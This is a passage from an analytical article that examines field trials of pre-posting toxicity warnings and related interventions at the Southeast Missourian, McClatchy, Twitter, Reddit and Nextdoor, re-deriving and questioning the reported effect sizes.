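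This makes Lang's comparison of the 2020 trial with January 2021 less certain. Pozzobon and colleagues found that some scores had changed within months, so OpenWeb may have been nudging a somewhat different set of comments by January. If it was nudging more borderline comments, that could help explain why more people left and why a larger share of the edits passed. Changes in scoring over time don't undermine the comparison between Groups A and B, as long as OpenWeb scored both groups with the same model at the same time.

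## Comparable trials at two newspaper publishers and on Twitter

The *Southeast Missourian*, a local newspaper in Missouri, tried warnings based on Perspective about a year and a half before OpenWeb did. Its publisher, Jon Rust, announced the pilot with Jigsaw on 14 November 2018 (Southeast Missourian, 2018). Until then the newspaper had relied on readers to report bad comments, which could stay on the site for hours. Google supplied the technology and a grant towards programming and staff costs.

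Rust originally planned to reject the worst comments outright. Three months later, in a Southeast Missourian update, Rust described a gentler system in which a moderator made the final decision. To see whether comments had changed, the newspaper ran everything readers had submitted since 2016 through Perspective. This approach largely avoids comparing old scores with new ones from a retrained model.

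### Three score bands at the Southeast Missourian

| Score band | What the writer saw | What happened to the comment | Share of comments before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No message | Appeared at once | 84.28% | 94.97% |
| Middle | A message asking them to consider the comment's civility | Appeared at once; moderators reviewed it if it still scored above the threshold | 11.78% | 4.88% |
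| High | A chance to rework the comment | Waited for a moderator unless the writer got the score down | 3.94% | 0.15% |

Rust gives the shares of comments in the middle and high bands, and the low band is the rest. The middle band shrank by 59% and the high band by 96%. The high band fell from about 39 in every 1,000 comments to between one and two.

The 96% fall is much less impressive given how the high band worked. Rust says almost everyone whose comment landed there reworked it so that it could appear immediately. If the analysis used the final version of each comment, which Rust doesn't specify, the band would have nearly emptied even if people's first drafts were as harsh as before. For example, if readers still typed 39 high-scoring comments in every 1,000 and reworded all but one or two, the analysis would show the same 96% fall.

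The middle band shrank too. Together, the high and middle bands fell from about 157 comments in every 1,000 to about 50, so writers weren't just rewording comments enough to move them from the high band into the middle one. But people could also reword comments to get them out of the middle band, and a lower score doesn't guarantee a more civil comment.

Rust's example was a comment about Joe Biden, then a former vice-president, who was travelling in Europe. The commenter accused Biden of telling Europeans that "America is an embarrassment" and replied that Biden was the embarrassment. Perspective scored both phrases as somewhat toxic, while Biden's name made little difference to the score. The commenter revised the comment several times, and its score moved between the middle and high bands a couple of times. The final version still contained both phrases, plus a complaint addressed to the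 "Google god". It scored just inside the middle band, so it appeared on the site and then went to moderators for review.

In one of the phrases that raised the score, the writer was reporting what someone else had said. The writer could also keep changing the text to see which message came back, which Coral's limit of one attempt was meant to prevent.

The newspaper had also put more people on moderation and covered more hours of the day, and it could ban someone for a particularly bad comment even if the comment never appeared. A few bans can make a big difference in a small comment section. Rust also doesn't say which months the "before" figures cover. If they included the 2016 presidential election or the weeks before the 2018 midterms, some of the fall may have happened because a campaign ended.

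A year into the pilot, Rust wrote in the Southeast Missourian (2019) that the tone had improved because of Jigsaw's technology "combined with clearer messaging and quicker moderator follow-up". That seems a fair description, so nobody can say how much the warning contributed. In surveys, ratings of the site as "civil" or "highly civil" rose by 17% after three months and were more than 29% above the starting level after a year. Rust doesn't give the number of respondents.

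The newspaper's experience with real names seems to weaken one possible explanation. It had begun requiring commenters to use them in April 2017, and the number of people commenting fell by more than half. But when staff examined four years of comments, they found that the rule had not changed the share or intensity of toxic ones. The newspaper dropped the rule in October 2019.

Quiziosity's *To clean up comments let AI tell users* (2020), a repost of a Wired article about OpenWeb's trial, omits these qualifications and attributes the whole 96% reduction to real-time feedback.

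### McClatchy's "controlled study"

McClatchy tested warnings through Coral's software. Jigsaw wrote in its February 2021 announcement that a "controlled study" found that 40% of users changed their comment in response to feedback. That sentence contains almost everything public about the result.

"Controlled" suggests that some users saw no warning, but Jigsaw gives no result for them. The 40% can only describe people who got the feedback, since no one else could respond to it. Jigsaw also doesn't say how many people took part, when the trial ran, which newspapers' sites it ran on, or how Jigsaw chose who saw the message. Nor does it report how many of the changes made a comment more civil, or how many people gave up. Without the threshold, the gap between this 40% and OpenWeb's 34% is hard to interpret.

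According to Quiziosity's repost, Jigsaw said in 2020 that a study with Coral found that 36% of people edited toxic language when prompted. This could be an earlier figure from the same study or the result of a separate one.

### Twitter's randomised trial

Unlike the newspapers and OpenWeb, Twitter (now X) published a trial with random assignment and full results for both groups. From 26 February to 8 April 2021, Katsaros and colleagues enrolled 219,052 users, 109,501 who could see prompts and 109,551 who could not. Twitter funded the research and employed all three authors at the time, including Katsaros, whose listed affiliation is Yale.

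People entered the trial the first time they tried to send a reply in English that Twitter's classifier scored above a threshold for offensive content. The system then assigned them at random to one of two groups. Everyone in both groups had therefore just written a reply that the classifier flagged, which avoids the ambiguity about who was in OpenWeb's Group A. People in the prompted group saw their text again with buttons to tweet it as it was, edit it or delete it. They saw at most two prompts a day. Unlike OpenWeb's system, Twitter's did not automatically reject replies after the prompt, so pressing "Tweet" published the original.

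Katsaros and colleagues then counted what each person actually sent.

| Average per user | Control | Prompted | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent | 6.20 | 5.80 | −0.40 (−6.4%) | 0.07 |
| All replies sent | 198.79 | 201.47 | +2.68 (+1.3%) | 2.50 |
| Tweets deleted after posting | 17.96 | 18.02 | +0.06 (+0.3%) | 0.41 |

With that standard error, the true reduction in offensive replies was probably between 4% and 9%, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other two differences could easily be due to chance.

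The figure for all replies helps address the worry that warnings silence people. Its margin of error runs from about two fewer replies per person to about eight more, so a fall of more than roughly 1% is unlikely. Some acceptable replies could still have disappeared, but people didn't noticeably withdraw from conversation. The researchers had also expected fewer deletions, because they thought prompted users would post fewer things they regretted, but they found no sign of a drop.

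### How a 31% response became a 6% reduction

People sent 69 of every 100 prompted tweets unchanged, revised 22 and cancelled 9, so they revised or cancelled 31% in total. Most of the gap between 31% and 6% has two causes.

Most revisions did not make the tweet less offensive. The three authors each compared the same 100 revised tweets with the originals and judged that 37 had become less offensive, 60 were equally offensive and three were worse. The 37% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. In a larger check with a similar result, outside annotators read 1,113 revised tweets without seeing the originals and judged 34% not toxic, though they had also judged 5% of flagged tweets not toxic before the trial.

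For every 100 prompts, users revised 22 tweets and cancelled 9, a total of 31. If 37% of the revisions were improvements, about 8 tweets improved, which together with the 9 cancellations makes about 17 useful responses.

The prompts also reached only a minority of offensive replies. The control group sent 6.2 offensive replies per person, but only about 2.1 per person met the conditions for a prompt. The limit of two prompts a day must account for some of the difference. Katsaros and colleagues don't explain the rest, which may come from other eligibility rules or from how they counted replies. Their totals work out like this for every 100 users:

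| Over the whole trial | Per 100 users |
|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent by the control group | 620 |
| Control group's replies that qualified for a prompt | 206 |
| Prompted group's replies that qualified for a prompt | 194 |
| Of those 194, cancelled | 17 |
| Of those 194, revised to be less offensive | 16 |

The cancellations and useful revisions removed about 33 of 620 offensive replies, or 5%. The prompted group also wrote 12 fewer qualifying replies to begin with. The total of 45 is reasonably close to the reduction of 40 that the researchers measured, given a margin of error of about 15. The figures shouldn't match exactly, because some of the "less offensive" revisions were still offensive and some people who cancelled a tweet may have sent another offensive reply soon after.

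On Twitter, 18% of revised tweets disguised a swear word, for instance with an asterisk, and 9% abbreviated one. The total, 27%, is close to OpenWeb's figure: 25.8% of the commenters who edited their comments apparently tried to trick the algorithm. But Twitter's users had no filter to get past, since they could have sent the original with one click. Some of them presumably thought an asterisk made the word politer, and some of those OpenWeb commenters may have thought so too.

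### Later behaviour on Twitter

The 12 qualifying replies that the prompted group never wrote are evidence that the prompt affected more than the tweet in front of the user. The gap widened with repetition. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer people went on to write a second qualifying reply, and 12.9% fewer reached a fifth. (Katsaros and colleagues put the second figure at 20% in their discussion, but their own counts, 8,232 people against 9,450, give 12.9%.)

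Users outside the trial also behaved slightly better. Of their replies to tweets that had qualified for a prompt, 2.9% were offensive when the tweet came from the prompted group, compared with 3.1% when it came from the control group. This is weaker evidence than the main result, with a probability of about 1 in 50 of seeing a difference that large by chance. It suggests that prompts could reduce insults from other people by preventing some quarrels from starting, even if nobody's character improves.

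People cancelled 11% of tweets at their first prompt, and the rate fell with each further prompt. Those who went on to trigger five or more prompts cancelled at the same 11% rate the first time as those who triggered only one, so they were receptive at first but got used to the message.

It is unclear how lasting this change was, because the prompts stayed on for the whole six weeks and users who had seen one knew that another might appear. The trial doesn't show what happened after the prompts stopped. As at OpenWeb, the same system triggered the prompts and measured the results, so a user who learned to write insults it couldn't recognise would have appeared to improve. The annotators' check on revised tweets reduces this concern for those tweets, but they didn't check later ones.

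### Twitter's earlier figures of 34% and 11%

Twitter had already published more flattering figures in May 2021. It said that 34% of people who saw a prompt revised their reply or decided not to send it, and that people wrote 11% fewer offensive replies afterwards (Nieman Lab, 2021). In its evidence to the UK Parliament that September, *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021), Twitter attributed both figures to tests that began in 2020.

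These were apparently different trials. The psychologist Martin Graff says the earlier one began in May 2020 on selected accounts. Twitter's *Tweeting with consideration* (2021) says that the early prompts sometimes appeared unnecessarily because the software couldn't tell abuse from sarcasm or friendly banter, and that the company improved the system before a wider release. When the paper by Katsaros and colleagues came out, a Twitter post called it a follow-up to the 2020 analysis and dated the follow-up to "late 2021". That date must be a mistake, since the paper puts it in February to April.

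The 34% corresponds to the later trial's 31%, so it doesn't measure improvement. Twitter didn't publish a control group for the 11%, and people who have just lost their temper tend to calm down anyway, but the randomised trial supports a figure of that size. After each person's first qualifying reply, which came before any prompt, the control group wrote about 116,600 more qualifying replies and the prompted group about 103,500, a difference of 11%. This is larger than the 6.4% because it covers only later replies that qualified for a prompt, not every offensive reply people sent.

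Twitter later reported that, when prompted, users in Brazil writing in Portuguese changed or deleted their replies about 47% of the time, compared with just over 30% for English-speaking users in the United States. The classifier behind the prompts may flag quite different things in each language, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Brazilians were more willing to reconsider.

### Other randomised studies

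Two further experiments intervened before people posted. For *Key to Kindness* (2024), Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues built the kind of phone keyboard that their workshop participants had imagined. It used Perspective with a threshold of 0.6. They tested eight designs and a control condition with 575 people on imitations of Twitter and WhatsApp. All the designs reduced toxicity. A 30-second delay mostly annoyed people, while prompts that appeared during typing and didn't block anything worked better. However, participants weren't writing to real opponents, and the experiment measured only what they wrote at the time.

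*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports a 63-day trial on Reddit with 97,616 users in 33 communities. The software checked a post against the community's own rules while the user was drafting it, so it covered rule-breaking in general, not just toxicity. Users who had the guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but moderators removed a smaller share of them, and the number of successful posts rose. The trial shows that advice before posting can reduce participation, although Twitter's prompt did not.

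In a later study, *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's behaviour through conversation instead of warnings. They invited Reddit users to talk to an AI chatbot after moderators had removed one of their comments and Perspective had scored it as toxic. About 12% agreed, giving 893 participants from seven communities. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five chatbots or to a control group that had no conversation. Some chatbots told stories or explained the community's rules, and others asked people to reflect on how they behaved online.

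With the later, less confrontational bots, 34% of conversations included some self-reflection and 11% included hostility. But over the four weeks after the removal, the researchers found no significant difference from the control group in comment toxicity, further removals or how much people commented.

A chatbot conversation is longer than a nudge but comes at a worse time, after the comment has been posted and removed. Participants also had to volunteer. Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who had good conversations may rarely have been toxic in the first place, which would leave little to improve. Many others already knew that they were being toxic, so a reminder couldn't do much for them, and some said they enjoyed it or thought their targets deserved it.

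The study was also too small to rule out an effect like Twitter's. If Twitter had run its trial with 893 people split evenly, the margin of error on its main result would have been about 37 percentage points either way, far more than the 6.4% it found. Foote and colleagues compared people with their own earlier behaviour, which makes the estimates more precise, but probably not enough to detect a change of a few percent.

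Changing what people see, rather than warning them about what they write, has had mixed results. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that reduced users' exposure to toxic posts. Users who were more toxic shared fewer toxic posts, but also fewer posts overall. They shared a higher proportion of the toxic posts they saw, which partly offset the benefit.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor filtered half the participants' newsfeeds to hide posts and comments that scored 0.7 or more on Perspective. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but the participants wrote no fewer offensive posts or comments. Offensive writing was so rare that the researchers could have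 detected only a large change. In the first trial, people wrote about one offensive comment per 80 users in a month, and the smallest effect the researchers could reliably detect was roughly half that rate.

Nextdoor didn't tell people that it had hidden their comments, whereas a nudge works only if the commenter sees it. Grüning and Katsaros cite an earlier, non-randomised study of Facebook. It found that people became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed a comment and notified them, but that their behaviour didn't change when Facebook hid the comment without telling them.
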